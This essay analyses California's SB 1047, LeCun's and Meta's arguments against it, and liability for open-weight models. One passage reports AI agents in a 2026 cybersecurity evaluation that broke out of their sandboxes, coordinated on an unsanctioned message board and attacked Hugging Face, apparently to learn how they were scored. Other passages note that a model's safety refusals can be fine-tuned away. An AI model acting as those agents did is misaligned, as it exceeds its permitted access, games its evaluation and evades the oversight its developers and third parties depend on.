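# Yann LeCun and Meta on SB 1047 and liability for open-weight AI models

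## What would SB 1047 have required of a company that publishes its model's weights?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill about the largest AI models. It would have required companies that train such models to take reasonable care to keep the models, and many modified copies of them, from causing or helping to cause a catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

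Yann LeCun and Meta were among SB 1047's best-known opponents. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was then Meta's chief AI scientist. He argued in public posts that the bill rested on an illusion and would kill open-source AI. Meta makes the Llama models and lets other developers build on them. By August 2024, it counted 20 million downloads of Llama 3, released in April, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, told the newspaper that Meta shared Wiener's goals but feared for "open source innovation". Meta also sent a letter formally opposing the bill.

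Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how an AI model responds. A company can keep them on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them so that anyone can download, run and modify it. A model with published weights is an open-weight model, though people in the 2024 debate usually called this "open source". The releaser, meaning the company that trained the model and published its weights, cannot take them back. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data, changes the model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital can fine-tune a general model to handle medical notes, and someone else can fine-tune it to stop refusing to help with weapons.

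Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, and two Assembly committees approved it in June and July with a single vote against, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). Wiener amended it heavily on 15 August in response to industry advice. The Assembly then passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9, according to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener's office listed the bill's supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun.

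### Which models the bill covered

As passed by both houses of the California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to a "covered model". Until 2027, that meant a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations, a measure of the computing used in training) and at a cost of more than $100 million. The developer had to reasonably estimate the cost itself, using average cloud prices at the start of training. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the FLOP threshold, but the $100 million threshold could have changed only through inflation adjustments or a new law. Since computing keeps getting cheaper, the dollar threshold would soon have determined which models were covered, as the blogger thezvi argued in *Guide to SB 1047*.

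As far as anyone outside the AI companies knew, no existing model met the test when the legislature was debating it. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the most advanced models had been trained with roughly a tenth of the threshold computing power. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it released the following month, with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 38% of the threshold. Meta's stake was in its future models, since the bill would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B or its fine-tuned copies. The rules for copies applied only to copies of covered models.

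### What the developer had to do

Before training a model, the developer would have needed cybersecurity capable of keeping out sophisticated attackers, the ability to shut the model down promptly, and a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections and its procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It also had to explain how the tests accounted for later modifications and when the developer would order a shutdown. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and show the full version to the Attorney General on request.

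Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. It would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make any harm traceable to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not have released the model. After release, it would have had to undergo annual outside audits (from 2026), provide an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

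Reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A developer could have met this standard even if someone misused its model. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

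The shutdown and cybersecurity duties in SB 1047 applied only to models "controlled by the developer". A company that published weights would have had to be able to shut down the copies on its own machines, but not the ones that strangers had downloaded. The ban on release and the duties to test, to take reasonable care over safeguards and to make harms traceable extended to derivatives in general, wherever they were running. SB 1047 therefore did not prohibit open weights or demand a remote kill switch, but it did require a company to consider, before publishing, what other people might turn the model into. Whether any company can do much about that was among the most disputed points in the debate.

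### Critical harm and the penalties

The bill defined critical harm narrowly. It meant one of the following, where a covered model or a derivative caused it or "materially enabled" it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
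- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious enough crime if a human did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence)
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere. It also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially. The developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm. Because this list included "release", publishing the weights could itself be the enabling act.

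Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained the limits the sponsors intended in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The original developer would not be responsible if a malicious actor could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. But a model that combined obscure virology papers into a bioweapon would not be exempt just because the papers were public.

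Under the bill, only the Attorney General could sue over these safety duties, though private plaintiffs kept any claims they had under existing law. A civil penalty required a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, on or after 1 January 2026. The harm did not have to reach the scale of a critical harm. A first violation could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the covered model, and any later violation up to 30%.

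The Attorney General could also have sought damages, punitive damages, legal fees and an injunction. After a catastrophe, the damages would probably have been far larger than the penalty, since the bill's benchmark for a catastrophe was $500 million in damage. The bill would also have voided any contract term, including one in the model's licence, that shifted this liability to users in exchange for access to the model.

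### Who answered for a modified copy

The original developer remained responsible for any "covered model derivative". This term included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered by means other than fine-tuning. It also included fine-tuned copies, until someone else used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune one, at a cost of more than $10 million. The result then became a new covered model, and the fine-tuner became its developer, with all the duties described above. The fine-tuner had to meet the whole threshold alone. According to Calvin, fine-tuning that others had done before the release did not count towards it.

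Suppose a company spends just over $100 million, and more than 10^26 FLOP, on training a model and then publishes the weights. A fine-tuner spends $2 million removing the safeguards, and a criminal uses the result to attack a power grid. The fine-tuner is not a "developer" under SB 1047 and has no obligations under the bill, though ordinary criminal and civil law still applies. The company that released the weights remains responsible for the modified copy, but it is liable only if the Attorney General shows that it breached a duty (say, by never testing how easily the safeguards could be removed) and that the breach caused the harm. The first penalty could then reach about $10 million, and the penalty for a later violation about $30 million.

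Fine-tuner B spends $12 million and uses more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a similar attack follows. This time B is responsible, as the developer of a new covered model. The size of B's first penalty is uncertain because the bill doesn't make clear whether "the computing power used to train the covered model" means B's fine-tuning alone or the original training as well. The maximum would be $1.2 million on the narrow reading and about $11.2 million on the broad one. The releaser's protocol still had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another dangerous covered model.

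B's $12 million may not buy enough compute to meet the FLOP condition. The bill's main threshold pairs 10^26 FLOP with $100 million, or $1 per 10^18 FLOP. At that price, 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost $30 million, and $12 million would buy only 1.2 × 10^25. Unless the price has fallen to 40 cents or less per 10^18 FLOP by the time B starts, the releaser remains responsible for B's model.

The bill also had a drafting flaw. Read literally, its clause on fine-tuned copies covered only those that stayed under the FLOP limit and cost *more* than $10 million, which would have left no one responsible for A's cheap copy. thezvi read the bill as leaving fine-tunes under $10 million with the original developer. Under a closing provision, courts were to interpret the act liberally to serve its purposes, which favours the same reading. A company sued over a model it had released would surely have argued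 for the literal reading.

### How the text changed

Critics aimed many of their objections at earlier versions, some of which were much stricter for open weights. The bill as introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no dollar threshold and could cover a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP if it was likely to perform as well as one trained with more. The 5 June text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) removed that performance test and added the $100 million condition. The privacy committee rewrote the rules for copies at its hearing on 18 June, and the August amendments produced nearly everything else in the final column below.

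| Provision | 7 February 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies subject to shutdown | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" | 5 June: those held by the original developer or a computing-cluster operator. 18 June: derivatives only if the developer controls them | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Fine-tuning that moves responsibility to the fine-tuner | No amount | 5 June: more than 25% of the original training compute. 18 June: 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million |
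| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Model's link to the harm | "Enable" | 5 June: "enable". 18 June: "caused or enabled" | "Caused or materially enabled" |
| Perjury penalty for false certification | Yes | Yes | No |

The switch from 25% to a fixed number made little difference for the smallest covered models, since a quarter of 10^26 FLOP is 2.5 × 10^25, close to the fixed 3 × 10^25. It made a large difference for larger models. Responsibility for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would have moved once fine-tuning used 3% of the original compute, rather than 25%.

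The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" probably mattered more to companies that release weights. Under the June text, reasonable assurance already did not mean certainty, but the standard still focused on whether the model was safe, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much fine-tuning by others. "Reasonable care" focused on how the developer had behaved. Meta declined to discuss the August amendments with the Los Angeles Times, although McKinley had said the week before that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix".

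### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting mainly to its threshold. Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He believed any framework had to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

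Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and thought that a California-only law "may well be warranted". On the same day, he announced that he had enlisted leading figures in AI to help the state, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In a statement from his office, Wiener complained that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had offered none of this input while there was time to use it.

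In his veto message, Newsom did not mention open source, published weights or fine-tuning. His point about high-risk settings matched an objection the California Chamber of Commerce had made on behalf of the bill's industry opponents, that the bill regulated the technology rather than its risky uses. But a law that addressed his point about small models would have had to cover more developers than SB 1047 did, including some that publish weights and have far smaller budgets than Meta.

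## Why did LeCun say the bill rested on an illusion and would kill open-source AI?

Unlike Newsom, who objected to which models SB 1047 covered, LeCun rejected the bill's premise that AI models might soon help to cause a catastrophe, and he thought that acting on this premise would do serious damage. He argued this on X between June and September 2024, in short posts that were often more scornful than detailed. "Regulating basic technology will put an end to innovation," he wrote in June, according to *The AI bill that has Big Tech panicked* (Piper, 2024). On 12 July, in a post reproduced in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024), he praised an argument by Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, against an "ignominious" bill that "would essentially kill open source AI". On 11 September, when the bill was on Newsom's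 desk, LeCun attacked the AI company employees who supported it.

In the posts, LeCun claimed that catastrophic risk from near-term AI is imaginary, that the law should regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology, and that liability would stop companies from publishing weights. One can accept the last claim while rejecting the first, as Piper partly did.

### Whether the risk was an illusion

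LeCun wrote that the regulation of AI research was "predicated on the illusion of 'existential risks'", which he blamed on "a handful of delusional think tanks". An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The Stack's *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech* ran LeCun's sentence under its headline.

The argument is most plausible as a claim about timing. AI might become dangerous one day, but if the next advances are hard and slow, a legislature in 2024 would be writing safety rules for machines that nobody yet knew how to build. LeCun came close to making this argument in a September post. More than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies had urged Newsom to sign the bill, citing easier access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.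 Hinton endorsed their letter, and LeCun replied the next day that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI could soon do. He blamed inexperience, "naïveté on how difficult the next steps in AI will be" and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead", as VentureBeat reported. People who work at a lab may well overrate it, but Hinton was an experienced researcher who had left Google the year before.

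Supporters also replied that the bill was not mainly about extinction. Lovely (2024) reports in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that Wiener and two of the bill's co-sponsors said they were far more focused on catastrophes well short of it. For example, a criminal gang with a good enough hacking tool might do $500 million of damage even if no machine were smarter than a person. Hinton, Bengio and two others argued in a public letter, which Lovely quotes, that such risks "could emerge within years, rather than decades". LeCun's argument about robot takeovers would not address these risks, even if it were entirely right.

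Piper saw a tension between LeCun's claims. If AI cannot cause mass casualties, she argued, no developer will ever have to pay for them, so the bill might embarrass its authors but would not end innovation. This is mostly right, though a company with a harmless model would still have had to pay for tests, audits and lawyers. Piper conceded that if she shared LeCun's view of the risk, she would think the bill "a pointless burden" and oppose it.

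LeCun also claimed that the overwhelming majority of AI scientists agreed with him. Piper wrote that surveys "repeatedly find the field divided nearly in half". She did not name the surveys, and researchers who fear powerful future AI may not have feared the models of 2024 or supported SB 1047. But if the field is split nearly in half, neither side has an overwhelming majority. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, does share some of LeCun's skepticism. He called "superintelligence" a science-fiction term in an October 2026 interview with Cerf (*Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026). He also blamed much of the alarm on naive young staff at Silicon Valley companies, which is close to what LeCun had said two years earlier.

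### What AI could do by 2026

In a September 2024 post, LeCun suggested that progress would be slower than the labs' employees expected. That now looks wrong, at least for hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scoring them.

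LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He may be right about the sandboxes, but his claim about the agents is harder to reconcile with METR's findings, since attacking an outside company was not part of their assignment. His diagnosis also gives little support to his case against SB 1047. If poor design and poor oversight cause these incidents, a law requiring developers to take reasonable care addresses the cause.

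The break-in is good evidence that large numbers of AI agents can carry out a real intrusion without a human directing them to the target. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because Hugging Face is far less critical than a power grid and the agents were trying to learn how a test was scored, not to take over. The incident also did not involve published weights, since OpenAI was running the agents itself. "Illusion" no longer seems a fair word for the cyber risks on the bill's list, but the incident provides little evidence about biological weapons and even less about extinction.

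In a June 2026 keynote at the United Nations, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), LeCun said that he did not expect human-level intelligence within two or three years and that large language models mostly store knowledge and repeat it at the right moment. He made an exception for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers automatically. But much hacking is coding, and an attacker also finds out quickly whether an attack has worked. A system that is very bad at housework, the sort of example LeCun favours, could therefore still be dangerous to a water company.

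### Motors, blenders and bombs

LeCun's second argument predates SB 1047. He told the news agency AFP in 2021 that he was "generally in favour of regulating a particular application rather than a technology", according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021). Ng gave the fullest version of this argument.

Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, defined a technology as a tool that people can apply in many ways, and an application as a specific use of it to meet a particular need. An electric motor is a technology, and putting it in a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb is an application. If a law made motor manufacturers liable whenever anyone used a motor to do harm, they would close down or make motors too feeble to be much use. The law might prevent some guided bombs, but we would also lose the blenders and the dialysis machines.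 Inspecting the motor would not show whether the blender is safe, either. Ng concluded that safety is a property of applications and not of models, a point he credited to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

Ng supported some regulation. In a later letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he said he would welcome watermarking standards and a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography.

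The analogy works well for everyday harms. If a hospital uses a general model to read scans and it misses a tumour, the hospital and the company that built the scanning product know far more about the risk than whoever trained the model. SB 1047 left that kind of case alone. Ng's imaginary motor law covers any harmful use, whatever the manufacturer did, whereas the final bill required a breach of duty and was concerned with catastrophes. (Ng was writing about an earlier text.)

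The analogy is weaker for catastrophes. A bomb-maker who can't get one company's motor can buy another, whereas an AI model might supply expertise that the attacker lacks, which is harder to get. Regulating applications also requires someone to regulate. An agency can revoke a hospital's licence, but it has no product to inspect when a criminal downloads a model and uses it to attack a power grid. A witness told Canada's Parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that sector-by-sector liability rules will be hard to apply to general-purpose AI because a single system can help with drug discovery, hack autonomously and help someone develop dangerous compounds. Application rules seem right for most uses of AI, but they are a poor fit for deliberate misuse by people who ignore rules, and addressing such misuse was a large part of SB 1047's purpose.

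Ng wrote that there is "no known defense" against someone fine-tuning an open model to remove its safety training. He concluded that liability would require the impossible, while the bill's supporters saw a reason to think harder before publishing the weights.

### Whether liability would have killed open models

In a post that Lovely quotes, LeCun warned that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die." He said that without open-source AI, there would be no start-up ecosystem and no academic research on large models.

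LeCun's point was about the companies that supply models to others. A start-up or university that cannot spend $100 million on training builds on a model that someone else has published. If that company's lawyers decide that publishing is too risky, the start-up loses the model it depends on, even though the bill never applied to the start-up. Supporters usually answered with the $100 million threshold. Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an op-ed that Wiener's office helped to arrange, wrote that the threshold ensured the bill would not hamper innovation among start-ups, but this does not address their dependence on models published by others.

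Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* argued that Meta might be able to comply only by withholding the weights of its Llama models. Meta trains the models to refuse dangerous requests, but it probably can't stop other people from fine-tuning the refusals away. The article discussed an earlier, stricter version of the bill. The final version's standard of reasonable care is easier to meet, though a cautious lawyer might still have advised against release.

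In the same article, Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill who blogs as thezvi, argued that if the bill blocked a release, the release deserved to be blocked. Piper was more torn. She thought a model capable of enabling mass casualties probably shouldn't be released, but that it would be a real loss if excessive legal caution held back harmless ones.

Bengio replied that nobody can recall published weights. He described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source but did not see it as always good, and gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms prohibited this, but the model was already out and "we can never go back". The developer of a closed model can cut off an abusive user or add a safeguard later, whereas the developer of an open model has to take precautions before release. Bengio wanted a democratic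 process to decide how much risk was acceptable, rather than "whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident". His example shows why release deserves care, but not that SB 1047 would have helped, since no existing model was large enough for the bill to cover.

That last fact also counts against LeCun's word "kill". Every model that start-ups and academics were using in 2024 would have remained available. The bill could only have cut off future models that cost more than $100 million to train, and that sum buys a better model each year as computing gets cheaper. So LeCun could more plausibly have feared that open models would fall further behind closed ones. This would have hurt start-ups that need the best models and academics who study them, but many others could have carried on.

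Because of the veto, LeCun's prediction was never tested, though a related one was in part. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported this in August 2024, when three of the top six open models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking Stoica helped devise, were already Chinese.

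Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese models took the lead anyway. The Chinese lab DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, less than four months after the veto, and R1 outperformed the American open models of the time. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese. If SB 1047 had become law, its opponents would surely have blamed it for this, and they would have been mostly wrong. The bill might still have widened the gap, but the state could have sought penalties only for harms from January 2026 onwards, after the year in Stoica's forecast had ended.

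The Chinese lead weakens LeCun's claim that start-ups would die, because they could have built on Chinese models if American companies had stopped publishing. It also weakens the case for the bill, because a California law that held back American releases would not have kept capable weights off the internet. SB 1047 would have applied to companies that did business in California, but a lab in China could publish weights without doing business there.

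### LeCun since leaving Meta

LeCun has left Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up that builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. He considers large language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). That view is consistent with his calm about the risks, though his company now also depends on it being right.

He has continued to support open models since leaving Meta, which suggests he was not simply repeating his employer's line in 2024. He told the United Nations audience that he had tried to persuade Meta's leadership to play an important role in a shared global model, but that the idea "didn't quite fly". He now promotes Project Tapestry, whose partners would train one open model together, keeping their own data and exchanging only the model's parameters.

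In 2024, however, he wrote mostly about innovation and start-ups, while in the keynote he was mainly concerned that a handful of American and Chinese companies would come to filter everyone's information, which he called dangerous for democracy and cultural diversity. He said that people had "very widely overstated" the danger of cyberattacks and bioweapons, and compared restricting access to AI with restricting the printing press in the 15th century. The same month, he made the same comparison about a US decision to block foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*).

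LeCun does accept that AI needs some kind of safety standards. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction but said that, with proper standards, developing AI was safer than building jets, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He added that developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. If the model is open, however, someone else can reverse that fine-tuning, as Ng admitted. Jets are also an odd comparison for an opponent of SB 1047, since Bengio had named aerospace in 2024 as an industry that we don't allow to assess its own safety.

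On 22 November, LeCun accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" and to keep himself in control. The suspicion that AI regulation serves a few large developers was also common in 2024, as Fortune (2024) noted. That suspicion fits SB 1047 poorly, because OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, both opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after getting several, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

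Amodei had written in July 2026 that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). The company wants mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, so LeCun's accusation overstates what it has asked for. But if the tests accounted for how easily other people could remove a model's safeguards, a capable open model might be unable to pass, and the rule would work much like a ban.

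## What did Meta object to, and how has it acted since?

LeCun attacked the premise of SB 1047, but Meta's formal case against the bill was narrower. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, made it in a five-page letter to Wiener in June 2024. In the passages that newspapers quoted, Sherman wrote that Meta shared the goal of "the safe and responsible development of the most capable AI models", and he did not dismiss the risk of catastrophe. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, the letter was Meta's first public opposition to state-level AI regulation.

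### The objections in Sherman's letter

Sherman complained that lawmakers "fundamentally misunderstand" AI technology. He was probably thinking of how companies divide the work, with one training a general model and others turning it into products that the first may never see.

He next objected that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". He wrote that there were no benchmarks for the safety testing it required, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. This was largely true. In June 2024, there was no agreed test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, let alone for whether someone could fine-tune it to do so. But a month earlier, at a summit in Seoul, Meta and other companies had promised governments that they would set risk thresholds for their most advanced models and would not deploy any model they could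 not keep below those thresholds. Meta could hardly keep that promise without tests of its own, and SB 1047 would have let each developer write its own testing procedure.

Sherman also objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Wiener had already promised to relax some of these. In early June, he said he would exempt open-source developers from liability for models that others had substantially fine-tuned, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported.

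Finally, Sherman argued that the bill "discourages a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete". LeCun made the same point about start-ups that depend on models published by others. Meta had some basis for speaking for them, since developers had downloaded Llama models more than 300 million times by August 2024, according to The Markup.

Sherman added that the bill would make the AI ecosystem "less safe" and introduce "regulatory fragmentation" (Fortune, 2024). He gave no reason for the safety claim in the sentence Fortune quoted. The California Chamber of Commerce and nine other business groups did give one in a letter of 8 May, arguing that the bill would hamper companies building AI that could protect Californians from dangerous models developed elsewhere. The software trade group SIIA (2024) published the letter.

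### What Meta said about modified copies

Meta's claims about downstream responsibility were more limited than they can seem. Sherman's phrase about unrealistic obligations implies that a developer cannot control modified copies of a model it has released, which is true. Meta also predicted that developers would publish less for fear of being held responsible for everything others did with their work. Someone could accept that prediction and still think the liability fair.

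In the quoted passages, Meta did not claim that whoever releases a model should have no liability for modified copies. It came closest when it complained of "disproportionate obligations on model developers", but a company that calls a burden disproportionate might still accept a smaller one. *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations*, a San Francisco Chronicle story republished by Government Technology, quotes that complaint. The blunter line in the same story, "it's not our responsibility", is a paraphrase of Meta's position by Ahmed Banafa, a San Jose State University professor who disagreed with it and compared AI developers with a carmaker whose seat belts fail.

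The Chamber's coalition explicitly made the stronger claim that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm". It argued that a developer could not foresee every harmful use of its model, let alone block it. Taken literally, that rule would exempt a developer from liability even if it had released its model without any testing. Meta belonged to some of the groups that signed, but the statement was not Meta's own.

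Other allies of Meta made different arguments. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM had launched, complained of "undue burdens" on open-source development but did not mention liability. Trade groups called the harms in the bill "theoretical" in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which was closer to LeCun's position.

### Wiener's reply and the August amendments

Wiener answered Sherman's letter the same day. "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing," he said. Both were accurate, but neither answered Sherman's point about startups. Wiener added that some in the technology industry opposed any AI regulation, however narrow.

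Wiener told the Chronicle that a developer would probably face liability under existing law after a catastrophe anyway, and that he wanted safety tests to prevent one. Meta had also warned that the bill would drive companies out of California. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in the state, so leaving would not exempt them, and that companies had made similar threats over California's data privacy law without carrying them out.

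The August amendments partly met Sherman's objection about standards. They dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, the state office that would have received developers' safety paperwork, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Developers would no longer have had to certify, at the risk of a perjury charge, that they had met an unfinished standard, but they would still have had to test for dangers that researchers could not yet measure well. In a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly after the amendments, House Science Committee Democrats called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge".

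Wiener presented the $10 million fine-tuning threshold and the narrower shutdown duty as responses to the open-source community (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). But a model's releaser remained responsible for fine-tunes that cost less than the threshold, which probably worried Meta most. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, thought the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and did little for academics or open-source developers.

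The amendments also did not address the objection about regulatory fragmentation. Wiener had some sympathy with it and said he probably would not have proposed the bill if Congress had acted, according to CalMatters (2024).

After the legislature passed the amended bill, Meta issued an unsigned statement calling it "well intended but not ready to become law". The company again said the bill would stifle AI development, cost jobs and break with California's tradition of open-source innovation. When Newsom vetoed it, Jamie Radice, a Meta public affairs manager, sent The Verge a statement welcoming the veto in almost the same terms. Neither statement, as quoted, named a clause that Meta wanted changed, whereas Anthropic had asked for specific amendments. Meta may have made proposals in private, but its public position by then was close to that of the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*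 (2024), which said "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill.

### Cautious lawyers and the European example

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes Understanding AI, made the most careful argument that SB 1047 would deter open releases. He thought that critics were attacking some provisions Wiener had already removed but were right about the main point. He wrote that big companies and their lawyers are "a conservative bunch". If one reading of a law exposes a company to millions of dollars of liability, a good lawyer will advise it to be cautious. He feared a market with strong proprietary models and much weaker open ones.

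Lee also asked whether Meta could defend itself in court by pointing to a model's benefits. A model that helps criminals break into computer systems may also help defenders find the weaknesses, and the defenders might gain more. Meta could probably have made that argument under the final standard of reasonable care, since courts in negligence cases often weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk it reduces. But no court had decided what reasonable care meant for someone publishing model weights. Meta's lawyers would have had to guess, and a company that guessed wrong could have faced damages for a catastrophe.

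Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, was more certain. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024, she wrote that the "natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She pointed to a federal report from the previous month that recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them. She also warned that companies might withhold models from California, citing Meta's recent decision not to release advanced multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in Europe because of Europe's "precautionary rules".

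The example shows that Meta will withhold a model when it dislikes the legal conditions, but it is weak evidence of how Meta would respond to downstream liability. Axios reported that Meta's difficulty was with European privacy law and the use of Europeans' data for training. Meta could also leave Europe out and release the model everywhere else, whereas releasing a covered model only outside California would not have freed it from SB 1047.

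Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), correcting Lofgren's claim that developers would need a "kill switch" for models that others were using. On standards, he pointed to the Seoul commitments and to draft federal guidance on the misuse of AI models. He argued that waiting for complete clarity would mean never legislating. He did not respond directly to her prediction that liability would stop open releases.

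### What Meta has accepted since

In February 2025, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, the kind of document it had promised in Seoul. Meta committed not to release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic cyberattack or a chemical or biological attack, unless it could first reduce the risk. Within eight months of Sherman's letter, Meta had adopted a rule that resembled the bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases, with the obvious difference that Meta would judge its own compliance.

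In April 2026, Meta replaced this framework with one that it called "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers three areas of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological, cybersecurity, and loss of control. These are close to the main categories of critical harm in SB 1047. Meta included loss of control although LeCun still calls an AI takeover science fiction.

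The objection that benchmarks did not exist is also much weaker now. When Meta launched its Muse Spark model that month, it reported that the model had refused 98% of requests on one bioweapons benchmark, according to Fortune (2026). A refusal rate is much less useful for published weights than for a model that Meta runs on its own servers, because someone can fine-tune the refusals away. Sherman's complaint therefore still has some merit for open models.

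In July 2025, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. He said the code created legal uncertainty for model developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it.

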